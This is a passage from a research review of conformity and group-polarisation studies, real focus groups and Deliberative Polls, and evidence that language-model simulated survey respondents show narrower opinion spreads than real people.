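Anonymity reduced errors only slightly. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that some informational influence remained, although they admitted that many students had not realised their answers were anonymous. Asch had found a larger drop when 14 participants wrote their answers while the majority still spoke aloud. Errors fell to 12.5 per cent, and no one followed the majority to its most extreme choices. All but one of the participants assumed that the experimenter would compare their answers with the majority's, so even this condition was not fully private.

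Deutsch and Gerard offered a pair of theatre tickets to each member of the five groups that made the fewest errors. The prize should have encouraged accuracy, but errors doubled. Seven of the 15 students in that condition said they had felt an obligation to the group, while none in the ordinary anonymous condition mentioned one. Deutsch and Gerard attribute the increase to normative influence. The students may also have trusted one another's answers more because everyone now had a reason to be careful, so the experiment doesn't completely separate normative from informational influence.

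### Who the others are

Both kinds of influence are treated as coming from a group outside the person. Spears objects that people can also trust a group because they belong to it, in which case social influence produces a real change of mind. Self-categorisation theory takes this position, which implies that the same majority should affect members and outsiders differently.

Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues (1990), in *Knowing what to think by knowing who you are*, tested conformity with Asch's task. According to InThinking's teaching page *Abrams et al (1990)*, the participants were psychology students. The experimenters introduced the three confederates either as fellow psychology students or as students of ancient history. Participants gave their answers aloud or wrote them down privately. The majority gave wrong answers on nine rounds.

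| Majority | Answering aloud | Answering privately |
|---|---|---|
| Fellow psychology students | 5.23 of 9 | 3.00 of 9 |
| Ancient history students | 0.75 of 9 | 2.33 of 9 |

Participants therefore conformed less to fellow members, and more to outsiders, when they answered privately on paper. They seem to have resisted the historians in public partly for show. Each condition had only about 12 people, so the exact averages are uncertain, but the difference between the two public conditions is very large. A focus group of nurses may therefore put more pressure on a nurse who disagrees than a mixed group would. A private questionnaire afterwards might show less agreement if she had disagreed with other nurses, and more if she had disagreed with outsiders.

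### How much the rate varies

Bond and Smith combined 133 experiments from 17 countries, with 4,627 participants. On average, people gave the majority's wrong answer 29 per cent of the time, and the rate ranged from 0 to 60 per cent. Close copies of Asch's procedure averaged 25 per cent, well below his own figure.

Bond and Smith found that conformity in the United States had declined steadily since the 1950s, rather than falling during student protests and rising again when protest died down, as the psychologist Knud Larsen had suggested. Conformity was higher in countries where international surveys of values showed that people put more weight on the group than on the individual. This cultural difference was a stronger predictor than the size of the majority. The evidence on particular countries is thin, however, as 97 of the experiments were American and ten countries contributed only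 one each.

People also conformed more when the lines were harder to tell apart, and women conformed somewhat more than men. In the American studies, majorities of outsiders had less influence, as Abrams and colleagues would expect. Whether the majority could learn the participant's answer made no significant difference, which is surprising given the findings of Asch and of Deutsch and Gerard. But only 14 experiments kept the answer from the majority, and they differed from the rest in many other ways, so the experiments that varied privacy directly are better evidence of its effect.

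A British study by Perrin and Spencer (1980) found conformity at the low end of the range. Its participants, who studied engineering, mathematics and chemistry, joined the wrong majority on one of 396 trials, according to the University of Derby. Perrin and Spencer called Asch's result "a child of its time", but later British studies found conformity close to Asch's level, so that verdict was too strong.

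### Money and politics

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's experiment at the University of Bern with five confederates and analysed data from 202 participants. The error rate was 33 per cent. It fell to 25 per cent in a second group that received one Swiss franc for each correct answer, a small reward for disagreeing with a room of strangers. Earlier studies of payment had conflicting results. In one, money halved conformity on an easy task but increased it on a difficult one, where other people's answers were presumably more useful as evidence.

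The same participants then answered five yes-or-no political questions. The confederates said yes to some and no to others, and Franzen and Mader randomly reversed the pattern for about half of the participants. When the confederates supported more power for trade unions, 72 per cent of participants agreed, compared with 29 per cent when the confederates opposed it. On more power for the federal government, the figures were 27 and 3 per cent. The gap averaged 38 percentage points across the five questions.

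Franzen and Mader call this a conformity rate of 38 per cent and compare it with the line task. That comparison depends on some assumptions. If nobody deliberately answered against the majority, the gap is the share of people whose answer depended on what the others said. But the experiment had no control group answering alone, so it can't show whether the yes-majorities or the no-majorities moved people further. An older experiment by Richard Crutchfield did have one. Of the 40 people answering individually, 19 per cent agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 58 per cent of the 50 people under group pressure. Both samples were small.

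The Bern participants had also just done ten rounds of the line task with the same confederates. Deutsch and Gerard found that people who began with the harder series, in which they judged the lines from memory, conformed more throughout. Giving in once may make it easier to give in again, which could have raised conformity on the political questions. Nobody asked the participants for their private views afterwards, so some may have changed only what they said aloud.

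### Minorities that do not waver

Minorities can also influence a group. Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux (1969) reversed Asch's design by making the confederates the minority. Two confederates called blue slides green in a group with four real participants. According to the study notes *Moscovici et al. (1969)*, 8.42 per cent of the participants' answers were green when the confederates said green for all 36 slides, compared with 1.25 per cent when they said it for only 24. Consistency mattered more than the number of times participants heard the minority's answer, since a third fewer green answers from the confederates reduced the participants' green answers by 85 per cent.

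The effect was much smaller than that of Asch's majorities, but it seems to have extended to private responses. In a colour discrimination test, participants who had faced the consistent minority also classified colours differently. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) describe the earlier study as having changed both public and private responses. Moscovici argued that majorities mainly produce public compliance, while minorities lead people to reconsider the question. The results with majorities of fellow psychology students don't fully fit this account, because those majorities kept much of their influence when participants answered privately.

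One or two firm opponents in a focus group may pull others towards them, whereas in the route to polarisation that Lamm and colleagues proposed, the minority crosses over. A transcript could understate the opponents' influence if people shift more in private than in public. A simulated group in which the opponents always soften by the second round would miss this influence.

### From lines to a focus group

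In Asch's experiments, the confederates gave no reasons and the experimenter discouraged discussion, so participants learned from the group only how many people disagreed with them. In a focus group, a member who moves towards the others may have heard a good argument. Franzen and Mader summarise a study by Mallinson and Hatemi that is closer to a focus group. After 30 to 45 minutes of face-to-face discussion of a local political issue, 38 per cent of participants changed their opinion, compared with 8 per cent of those who only read information contradicting their view. The study had 58 participants, and its results don't separate the effect of the arguments from that of social pressure.

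Focus group members can also persuade each other, whereas Asch's confederates never changed their minds. Unanimous opposition is probably less common in focus groups, and Asch's results suggest that one other dissenter removes most of the pressure to conform. But a potential ally may not speak up, and silence is a larger problem in focus groups than in a laboratory where everyone has to answer in turn.

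In Asch's line experiments, almost every error could be attributed to the majority. Opinions have no correct answer, so measuring conformity requires knowing what each member thought before the discussion. Asking members to write down a private rating beforehand may make them more independent during the discussion. Deutsch and Gerard's students conformed far less after writing down their own answers, and even an erasable note that nobody else would see reduced their errors by a third. A comparison between human and simulated groups is therefore fair only if both give such ratings or neither does. A simulated participant whose instructions repeat its starting rating at every turn also has a stronger reminder than any human member.

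The patterns in these experiments are more likely than the rates to carry over to focus groups. Some people yield repeatedly and others never do, an ally makes dissent easier, and the pressure depends on whether the others are fellow group members or outsiders. The rates are not targets for a simulated group, because the experiments don't imply that a third of its members should agree with something they don't believe. Researchers have also given versions of Asch's task to language models. Those results should also be compared with human results person by person, since a model can match the average rate with the wrong mix of people who yield and people who don't.

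## Studies of real focus groups and organised public discussions

Asch planted a unanimous majority, and Moscovici and Zavalloni told their students to agree on a rating. Focus groups usually have neither a planted majority nor an instruction to agree, so the laboratory effects may not carry over, and few researchers have checked. *Toward a social psychological programme for improving focus group methods* describes research on how well the method works as scant. Opinion change has been measured much better in organised public discussions, where citizens talk about policy in small moderated groups, so most of the numbers in this section come from those discussions.

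### Ratings before and after a focus group

Sussman, Burton and colleagues (1991), in *Use of Focus Groups In Developing an Adolescent Tobacco Use Cessation Program*, came closest to a direct test. They ran 31 focus groups in which high school students in Southern California and Illinois thought up ways to recruit young tobacco users into a school clinic that would help them quit. The students filled in questionnaires before and after the discussion. Afterwards they rated all of their strategies as more likely to succeed, and as more likely to get them to join if they used tobacco themselves. The result held across school grades, both regions, users and non-users, and types of strategy.

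Sussman and colleagues interpret this as group polarisation, which fits if the students already favoured the strategies before the discussions. But the students may also have come to like the ideas more because they had suggested them, or may have wanted to please the adults running the groups. A stronger test would have included proposals the students disliked, which discussion should have made even less popular if the groups polarised. The discussions also produced few new types of strategy, although members could still have heard new arguments for the ones they already had in mind.

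*Focus groups as sites of influential interaction* (Zorn, Roper and colleagues, 2006) reports that people who took part in focus groups on biotechnology became more confident and more motivated to join public discussions of it. They also formed, modified and contested attitudes towards science and scientists as they talked. This was a case study, so it can't establish how often focus groups have such effects or how large the effects are. It suggests that members of a focus group may form opinions they didn't have before, a change that a rating scale without a "no opinion" option would miss.

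### What people say in groups and in interviews

Researchers have compared focus groups with individual interviews more carefully, though mainly to count what people say. Guest, Namey and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing focus groups and individual interviews*, ran a randomised experiment with 350 African American men in Durham, North Carolina. According to *Learning about focus groups from an RCT*, a summary by FHI 360, where some of the team worked, the researchers assigned 310 men to 40 focus groups and interviewed the other 40 individually. The same woman led every session and asked the same 13 questions.

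When she asked men about the most common health problems in their community, the interviews produced 31 different answers and the groups 32. The groups involved nearly eight times as many men, so each extra man added very little to the list. Either the men in a group had mostly the same problems in mind, or they had too little time to list the rest.

The researchers also counted unprompted sensitive disclosures, such as personal experiences of something illegal or stigmatised. All ten kinds came up more often in the focus groups than in the interviews, and the difference was statistically significant for four. Mental illness came up 15 times in the groups and six times in the interviews. FHI 360 suggests that once one man shares something personal, others feel more comfortable doing so. The interviewer was white, which may also have made the one-to-one conversations more guarded.

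The interviews produced more mentions per man, with 6 among 40 men (15 per cent) compared with 15 among 310 men in the groups (about 5 per cent). The higher total from the groups therefore doesn't show that they made individual men franker. The lower rate doesn't show that the groups silenced anyone either, because each interviewed man had the whole session to himself. Given how few mentions there were per man in these groups, a simulated group of eight talkative participants who all volunteer a personal experience would not resemble them.

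The marketing researchers McQuarrie and McIntyre suggest that group interviews are better than individual ones for studying commonly held attitudes, beliefs and behaviour, according to *Individual versus group interviews*, an article in the market research magazine Quirk's. A view that only one member holds may not come up, or that member may drop it after the first reply.

### Members who say nothing

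A focus group member who disagrees can keep quiet. The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann made this kind of silence central to her theory of public opinion, the spiral of silence. In her theory, people who believe they are in the minority stop speaking up because they fear isolation. This makes their view seem rarer than it is and discourages others who share it.

Suppose four people in a group of ten oppose a plan. Two of them sense that they are outnumbered and say nothing. One of the other two, hearing only one ally, decides that arguing is pointless and stops. The transcript then shows one persistent opponent instead of four, although nobody has changed their mind. Noelle-Neumann's theory concerned whole societies, and surveys have generally found only a weak link between feeling outnumbered and staying silent. The pressure to stay silent may be stronger in a small group of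 strangers, because everyone can see who is disagreeing.

Method papers on focus groups often describe how group pressure and dominant members can suppress some views. Simply Psychology's *Focus Group Discussion* covers Kitzinger's earlier analysis of 52 groups, with about 350 people in total, discussing media messages about AIDS, where group pressure could silence minority views. Smithson (2000) warns that one or more dominant members can leave room for only one opinion, and that group dynamics can obscure more controversial views. *Rethinking Focus Groups* (2025) treats conformity and dominance as biases that damage the data, and proposes an alternative format, Anchored Positional Responding.

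Who stays quiet depends partly on status. *The Development and Practice of Focus Groups in Iran* (Azeri Matin, 2025) describes groups of 25- to 29-year-olds in Tehran. People from richer backgrounds often dominated, while those from poorer areas held back. Men in mixed groups sometimes censored themselves, and people spoke more openly in private homes than in institutions, which they associated with surveillance. In one group, a participant whom Azeri Matin describes as neurotic led the others to avoid disagreement. These are one researcher's impressions, without ratings, so they show who talked more but not whose opinion the group adopted.

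*Beyond Polarization* covers Shaping Our Future, an online event held with 38 American colleges and universities in 2021, in which 617 people discussed political, climate and economic reforms in 116 small groups. On an average agenda item, 28 per cent of a group's members said nothing, even though an automated moderator ran a queue of speakers and limited each turn to 45 seconds.

Members who did not speak also tended to change their opinions in line with what their group said. A language model rated each of 6,232 statements as opposing a proposal (0), neutral (1) or supporting it (2), and the researchers compared each group's average rating with its later change of opinion on a scale from 0 to 10. Each additional point in the average rating was associated with a rise of 1.60 points in the group's average opinion, and of 1.19 points among members who had not spoken on that item. A group whose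 statements averaged 1.5 would therefore end about 0.8 points more favourable than a group with the same starting opinion whose statements averaged 1.

Opinions tended to shift more when speakers backed their support with examples or anecdotes. New ideas made no detectable difference, which fits poorly with persuasive arguments theory. But everyone had read a briefing paper covering the main arguments, so speakers may have had little to add. The comparison also doesn't prove that the discussion caused the shifts, because members may have become more favourable to a proposal while reading the briefing and then spoken in support of it.

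### Like-minded citizens in Colorado

The best-known field evidence of polarisation comes from Colorado. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, brought together 63 citizens from mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. Groups of about six people from the same city discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Each group tried to reach a common position, and members recorded their own views anonymously before and after the discussion.

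Liberals became more liberal on all three issues and conservatives became more conservative, so the gap between the cities grew. Members of the same group also ended up closer together in their views. Both effects appeared in the anonymous answers, which makes public conformity alone an unlikely explanation. Each group therefore polarised and converged at once, as in outcome A of the opening example. A general tendency to agree with any proposal can't explain these opposite shifts, though it might explain the results for the students in California and Illinois.

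The study had only 63 participants, and they were not independent cases, because members of a group influence each other. It also had no groups that mixed people from the two cities, which would have shown how much the result depended on people meeting only their own side.

### Mixed groups in Deliberative Polls

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, developed the Deliberative Poll, a format that differs from the Colorado study in almost every respect. Organisers recruit a random sample of the public and divide it at random into small groups. Participants receive a briefing paper with arguments for and against each proposal. Moderated discussions alternate with sessions in which experts with opposing views answer the groups' questions. Participants answer the same confidential questionnaire before and after, and the groups never vote or try to agree.

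Results from 21 of these polls, in Britain, the United States, China, Australia, Bulgaria and the European Union, cover 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Counting each group once for every issue it discussed gives 2,601 cases. The next table shows the average results converted to the -3 to +3 scale used in the opening example.

| Result | Average on a scale from 0 to 1 | Same result on a scale from -3 to +3 |
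|---|---|---|
| Group mean, towards the nearer extreme | -0.022 | -0.13 |
| Fall in within-group spread (SD) | 0.013 | 0.08 |
| Distance that an individual moved, in either direction | 0.203 | 1.2 |

The group mean moved towards the nearer extreme in 45 per cent of cases, so moderation was slightly more common than polarisation. The spread of opinions fell in 60 per cent of cases. Groups moved towards the starting opinions of their men, or of their richer or better-educated members, slightly less than half the time. The loudest members of a group may therefore have less effect on private opinions than a reader of the transcript would expect.

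People changed their minds by more than a point on average on the seven-point scale, but the changes mostly cancelled out. These figures also imply that full consensus was rare. If one group in ten had gone from an SD of 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale to full agreement, the average SD would have fallen by 0.025, about twice the actual fall, unless other groups had spread apart.

Fishkin and his collaborators have produced much of the evidence on Deliberative Polls, so work by other researchers is a useful check. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, studied a large event on American fiscal policy whose organisers randomly assigned people to discussion tables. They used a statistical model that separates real changes in preference from measurement error, and they too found no general tendency for groups to polarise.

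### America in One Room

America in One Room was a Deliberative Poll that brought together people from opposing political parties. It gathered 526 registered voters at a hotel in Dallas over a weekend in September 2019, and all but three finished it. They discussed 47 proposals in groups of about 13, and rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). A control group of 844 people answered the questionnaires without attending.

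*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average positions of Democrats and Republicans moved significantly closer on 20 of the 26 proposals that had sharply divided them at the start, while the control group hardly changed. Participants also became less hostile to the other party. On a warmth scale, Democrats' ratings of Republicans rose by 13 points and Republicans' ratings of Democrats rose by 14.

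The table shows four of the larger changes of opinion. The last column is the average for a hypothetical group with equal numbers from each party.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap between parties | Evenly mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept fewer refugees | 3.30 to 2.39 | 7.05 to 4.72 | 3.75 to 2.33 | 5.2 to 3.6 |
| Continue DACA, a scheme protecting immigrants who arrived as children | 8.74 to 9.25 | 4.64 to 6.11 | 4.10 to 3.14 | 6.7 to 7.7 |
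| Give every newborn a government savings bond | 6.82 to 3.51 | 2.68 to 1.35 | 4.14 to 2.16 | 4.8 to 2.4 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16 to 8.56 | 4.24 to 6.15 | 2.92 to 2.41 | 5.7 to 7.4 |

On all four proposals, both parties moved in the same direction, and the gap between them shrank because one moved further. The party that moved less still became more extreme. On the last three proposals, the evenly mixed group also moved further from the neutral point of 5 in the direction it already leaned, which is group polarisation as defined here. So an event can reduce the division between two parties while its groups polarise.

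Participants with extreme views usually moderated them without changing sides. Republicans who had rated DACA at 0 ended at an average of 3.67, and those who had rated the refugee proposal at 10 ended at 6.49. On the trade agreement, though, Republicans who started at 0 finished at 5.05, just past neutral.

Ten months later, opinions had largely returned to where they began, and Fishkin and colleagues conclude that the long-term effects on policy views appear to vanish when compared with the control group. They argue that this matters little for consulting the public, because the aim is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh. Market research often aims to predict what people will think or do later, so the reversal is a problem there.

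### People who answer twice without a discussion

The control groups also show that people change their answers when merely asked again, which is a problem for simple before-and-after studies. *Beyond Polarization* compares participants with controls in two online Deliberative Polls held with Meta. The 2022 poll, on the metaverse, had 6,342 participants in 32 countries and 6,101 controls. The 2023 poll, on generative AI, had 1,529 participants and 1,094 controls.

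Among the controls, variance (the square of the SD) typically fell by 6.8 per cent at the first event and 5.8 per cent at the second, and it fell on nearly every question. Among participants, it typically fell by 4.0 and 9.3 per cent, but the change varied much more between questions. At the first event, variance rose on 28 of 71 questions among participants, compared with two among the controls. On some questions, discussion therefore kept apart people whose answers would otherwise have drifted closer.

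These figures are for all participants pooled, so the members of a single group could still have converged, but they give a rough idea of how much convergence to discount. A fall of about 6 or 7 per cent in variance means the SD falls by just over 3 per cent. For a group with an SD of 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale, that is about 0.008, more than half of the average fall of 0.013 in the 21 polls.

*Beyond Polarization* also measures how far people kept their positions relative to one another, using a statistic called Kendall's τ. It compares every pair of people and checks whether the one who was more favourable before is still more favourable afterwards:

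τ = (pairs that keep their order − pairs that reverse) ÷ all pairs

At the 2022 event, the typical τ was 0.296 for controls and 0.248 for participants, so about 65 and 62 per cent of pairs kept their order. The difference appeared on 69 of 71 questions but was small compared with the reshuffling that happened without any discussion. Much of the change in a before-and-after study may therefore come from people answering slightly differently on a different day. This also applies to Sussman and colleagues' students, although answering twice would not obviously make them more favourable to every strategy.

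### Why the results differ

The wider literature is divided in the same way as Colorado and the Deliberative Polls. *Beyond Polarization* describes a review by Caluwaerts and colleagues of 80 papers, which found that about as many reported an increase in polarisation after deliberation as reported a decrease. Differences in the design of the discussions probably explain much of the disagreement.

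The mix of views in a group seems to matter most. The Colorado groups were made up of people who already agreed, so they would mostly have heard arguments for their own side, while random assignment gives the groups in a Deliberative Poll a range of views. The experiments with undergraduates support this explanation, since groups divided into two equal camps moved towards the middle. The polls' briefing papers and expert panels also add balance by supplying arguments that nobody in the group might have raised. But information alone doesn't seem to be enough, because in polls that tested the briefing separately, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all.

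The task matters too. The Colorado groups were trying to agree, which encourages people to give way. Deliberative Polls also discourage participants from announcing their final positions, and moderators don't ask for a show of hands. Members who don't know exactly where the others stand have less to conform to, and less reason to outdo one another in supporting a popular view.

Comparing the two can't show how much each feature contributes, because the designs differ in every feature. The slight moderation in the polls may also be partly a measurement effect. Some groups lean one way at the start only because a few members happened to give unusually high or low ratings that day, and those groups will tend to look more moderate when members answer again.

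An ordinary focus group combines features of both designs. As in a Deliberative Poll, its members don't have to agree, but they often state their positions openly and usually have no balanced briefing or expert panel. Recruiters often choose people with similar backgrounds so that they will talk freely, as Azeri Matin recommends, and similar people may lean the same way. A focus group of committed customers is therefore closer to the Colorado study, while one with a deliberate mix of supporters and opponents is closer to a Deliberative Poll.

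### A range for simulated focus groups

A simulated group's behaviour should therefore depend on who is in it. The next table gives rough bounds on a scale from -3 to +3. The mean shifts for like-minded groups come from the laboratory experiments, and most of the figures for mixed groups come from Deliberative Polls.

| Measure | Like-minded groups | Mixed, moderated groups |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | +0.1 to +0.8 | about -0.1 on average, with large shifts either way on some issues |
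| Change in spread | usually falls | about -0.1 on average, with no fall in roughly two cases in five |
| Full consensus | more likely, especially if members must agree | rare |
| Minority survival | few opponents at the start | many opponents soften but stay on their side |

These bounds apply to averages over many groups, so any single group can fall outside them. A set of mixed simulated groups would be unrealistic if nearly all of them ended in full consensus, if the spread always fell, or if nobody moved. If the transcripts are also meant to look human, some participants should say nothing on some topics, and their private ratings should still be able to change.

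The bounds are too loose to serve as precise targets. Participants in Deliberative Polls probably change their minds more than those in a ninety-minute focus group, because the polls can last a whole weekend and provide far more information. The laboratory shifts may be too large, for the reasons Turner gives. Sussman and colleagues measured opinions before and after real focus groups, but their participants were adolescents rating their own ideas about a single subject. This is very little direct evidence for such a widely used method, and we can learn almost nothing from it about what happens to a focus group that starts out divided.

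## Survey comparisons: how widely simulated people differ before they talk

The human shifts described so far happened in groups whose members already disagreed at least a little. If six simulated customers all mildly like a product before the discussion, they have no opponent to win over and no camps to split into, so their discussion can't resemble that of the human groups.

Researchers can check the starting range of opinions without running a discussion. They take a survey that people have already answered, give a model a persona for each respondent, ask it the same questions one persona at a time, and compare the two sets of answers.

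### Similar averages, different ranges

Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Averages*, made this comparison using a Korean experiment from 2010 on buying instant noodles. The data had never been public, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Respondents considered 12 promotions, such as a coupon or a free gift on one of three brands, and said whether they would buy, which brand, and how many packs. Ten models, given matching demographic profiles, then answered the same questions.

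Several models came fairly close to the average number of packs, with the best missing by 0.73 on average. They matched the distribution of answers less well. Moon and colleagues measured this with the Wasserstein distance, which is how far, on average, the answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If half of a group buys one pack and half buys nine, a simulation in which everyone buys five has the right mean but a distance of four packs. The closest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was 1.47 packs away from the human answers. Ignoring the promotions and using the pooled human distribution for each one gave a distance of only 0.64.

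The models did much better on brand choice, where the best one came closer than the pooled human answers did. On whether to buy at all, four of the ten models had every simulated person buying under every promotion. They were only about five percentage points off, since nearly all the real respondents would buy too, but they missed the one person in twenty who wouldn't.

Few studies include checks that would reveal this. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, found 52 empirical papers that apply predictions from simulated respondents. Of these, 35 checked nothing beyond the average answer to each question, 11 checked the distribution of answers, and 6 compared simulated answers with those of the individual people.

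The most useful figure is the spread ratio, the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by that of the human ones. A ratio of 1 means the simulated answers vary as much as the human ones, and 0.5 means they vary half as much. Ahn and colleagues calculated it for each question in four datasets and report the median. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, calculated it for each question and country in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, and averaged the results.

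| Source | Human answers | Simulated by | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and colleagues | 133 questions from 18 studies, 1,728 people | GPT-4.1, given each person's earlier survey answers | 0.63 |
| Ahn and colleagues | 49 survey questions, 2,057 people | a model given similar records | 0.58 |
| Ahn and colleagues | 556 outcomes from social science experiments, 55,751 people | a model trained on 170 other experiments | 0.49 |
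| Ahn and colleagues | 4 questions from a 2016 American election survey, 4,256 people | GPT-3 | 0.99 |
| Ziaei | 6 questions in 12 countries | GPT-4o | 0.58 |
| Ziaei | the same | Claude Opus 4 | 0.60 |
| Ziaei | the same | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.65 |
| Ziaei | the same | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.87 |

Most of these ratios lie between a half and two thirds, which has a large effect on the make-up of small groups. Suppose opinions in a population follow a bell curve with a mean of +1 and an SD of 1.3, so that about 22 per cent of people are against a proposal. About 22 per cent of random groups of six will also contain no opponent. If the SD is halved to 0.65, only 6 per cent of people are against, and 68 per cent of groups contain no opponent. Lamm and colleagues think most polarisation happens when a minority crosses over to the other side, and most of the simulated groups would have no such minority.

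### Narrow subgroups and wide gaps between them

Some evidence seems to point the other way. In September 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published a test of synthetic surveys. The main report, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), concludes that simulated respondents estimate public opinion poorly and make especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. The more detailed *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic subgroups and also made some answers look nearly universal.

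Both can be true, because the differences between subgroups and the differences inside them are separate quantities. For subgroups of equal size:

Variance of all answers = average variance within subgroups + variance of the subgroup averages

In the invented example below, five people from each of two parties rate a proposal from -3 to +3.

| | Party A | Party B | Gap between party averages | SD within each party | SD of all ten |
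|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | -1, 0, 1, 2, 3 | -3, -2, -1, 0, 1 | 2.0 | 1.41 | 1.73 |
| Simulated people | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 | -2, -2, -2, -1, -1 | 3.2 | 0.49 | 1.67 |

The simulated parties are further apart than the real ones, and each is far more uniform. These two errors almost cancel in the overall SD (last column), so a researcher who checked only that figure would conclude that the simulation had the right spread. A simulated focus group recruited from party A would start with five supporters, whereas the real one included an opponent and an undecided member. A simulated mixed group would start as two uniform camps, although the real parties overlapped.

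Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten American and Canadian surveys on seven subjects, including health, crime and politics. The models compressed the differences between groups on some subjects and exaggerated them on others, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. For example, they erased differences in access to services but exaggerated others by education, sex and race. Using the survey's overall average for every group would have been more accurate than using the models' answers for particular groups.

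### Choosing the likeliest answer

Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, tested GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 on two questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies, about abortion and unauthorised immigrants. They found severe homogenisation, meaning that minority opinions were too rare within the simulated subgroups. They suggest that this follows from training a model to be right as often as possible, which would also explain the inconsistent gaps.

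Their argument needs only a line of algebra. A share p of some group holds opinion X and the rest hold opinion Y. A model that doesn't know which kind of person it is dealing with answers X with probability q. Its chance of matching the person is:

r = q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

Each increase in q changes r by 2p − 1 times as much, so if p is above one half, r keeps rising until q reaches 1. With p at 60 per cent, a model that gives X 60 per cent of the time, as the group does, matches 52 per cent of people (0.36 + 0.16). A model that always gives X scores higher, at 60 per cent, even though its answers are less realistic.

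The same rule distorts the gaps between parties. If 60 per cent of one party and 40 per cent of the other hold X, a model that always gives each party's most common answer turns a 20-point gap into a 100-point one. If the figures are 80 and 60 per cent, X is the most common answer in both parties and the 20-point gap disappears. Real models don't follow the rule this strictly, but a tendency towards it would produce the mix of exaggerated and compressed gaps that Ratto reports.

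Li and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and contrast it with a more familiar one, that the training text over-represents some opinions. Both could be true, because biased text could affect which answer a model treats as the most common. Ziaei provides some evidence that scoring by accuracy rewards uniformity. Always giving the most common answer to each question matched 52.6 per cent of the real respondents, and GPT-4o, with a persona for every respondent, matched 52.8 per cent. Giving the most common answer in each country matched 63.2 per cent, more than any model, even though it gives everyone in a country the same opinion.

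Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than its most likely output, did little to widen the spread of answers. Ziaei took two models that had been further trained on survey answers and raised the temperature from 0, where a model always picks its most likely output, to 1, where it samples from its unaltered probabilities. The spread ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.51 for one model and from 0.62 to 0.65 for the other, so the narrowing lay mostly in the probabilities themselves. Ziaei didn't try temperatures above 1, which would add variety, though possibly of a random kind.

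Asking the model to write out its reasoning before answering doesn't seem to help either. In the noodle study, this moved the distributions further from the human ones. Perhaps a model that has to justify a purchase chooses the one that is easiest to defend, but Moon and colleagues' comparison doesn't establish the reason.

### Predicting from thin information

Part of the narrowing has nothing to do with language models. Any method that makes a best guess about a person from a few facts will give a narrower range of answers than people do. If all a forecaster knows is someone's age and sex, the best guess is the average for people of that age and sex, and averages vary less than individuals. For an ordinary regression the size of the effect is exact:

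SD of predictions ÷ SD of real answers = √R²

R² is the share of the variance in real answers that the predictions explain. If age and sex explain 9 per cent, the standard deviation of the predictions is 30 per cent of that of the real answers. This narrower spread is correct for a forecast, but simulated participants should vary as much as real people do.

Ahn and colleagues fitted a regression of this kind to the records behind the simulated people in the 18 studies. It explained 9.0 per cent of the variance in how far each person's answer was from the average answer to that question. GPT-4.1, given the same records but not other people's answers to the question, explained 4.4 per cent. If its predictions were the best guesses possible at that level of accuracy, their spread ratio would be about 0.21, but it was 0.63. The simulated people therefore differed from one another less than real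 people did but three times as much as the model's accuracy justified, and most of their differences were unrelated to those between the real respondents.

When statisticians need realistic individuals rather than forecasts, they restore the missing variation by drawing each answer at random from the range around the prediction. A researcher can do the equivalent with a language model by asking for a distribution instead of one answer. For example, the researcher can ask what percentage of nurses over 50 would give each rating, then assign ratings to the simulated nurses in those proportions.

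Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* provides some support for this. Prolific, an online survey platform, questioned 996 Americans on politics and consumer subjects and then simulated them. Having the model play each respondent from a demographic persona gave three times the distributional error of asking it for an aggregate. Prolific has a commercial reason to find fault with simulated respondents, but no obvious reason to prefer one of these two methods of simulation over the other.

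The accuracy of a stated distribution is limited by the model's knowledge of the subject. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns tested the THESEUS system, which came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. This matters for focus groups, which companies often hold about products that nobody has polled on yet. Verasight, which published the report, sells surveys of real people, so it too has an interest in the result.

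Models tend to pick safe numbers when asked for a rating, so another remedy some researchers use is to let the simulated person reply in ordinary words and have a program score the text. The program measures how similar the reply is to a reference statement for each point on the scale, such as "I would definitely buy this", and converts the similarities to probabilities. For example, if a lukewarm reply has similarities of 0.60, 0.66, 0.72, 0.70 and 0.62 to the five statements, subtracting the lowest from each and rescaling the results to add up to 100 per cent gives probabilities of 0, 20, 40, 33 and 7 per cent for ratings from 1 to 5.

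This spreads the ratings out, but the participants' replies may not differ to match, and in a focus group the other participants see only the replies. If every participant writes much the same lukewarm reply, each will have much the same five probabilities, and drawing from them will give some participants a 2 and others a 5 even though they say the same thing. The same problem arises when a researcher assigns ratings from a distribution, unless the model then writes reasons that fit the rating.

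### Training that narrows a model's answers

A language model first learns to continue text of all kinds. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly, a stage called post-training. Ziaei followed one model through this process, using personas of about 60 words that covered age, sex, country, religion and broad values.

| Stage | Spread ratio | Matches with real answers |
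|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B before post-training | 1.22 | 50.3% |
| After training on example instructions and answers | 0.59 | 51.2% |
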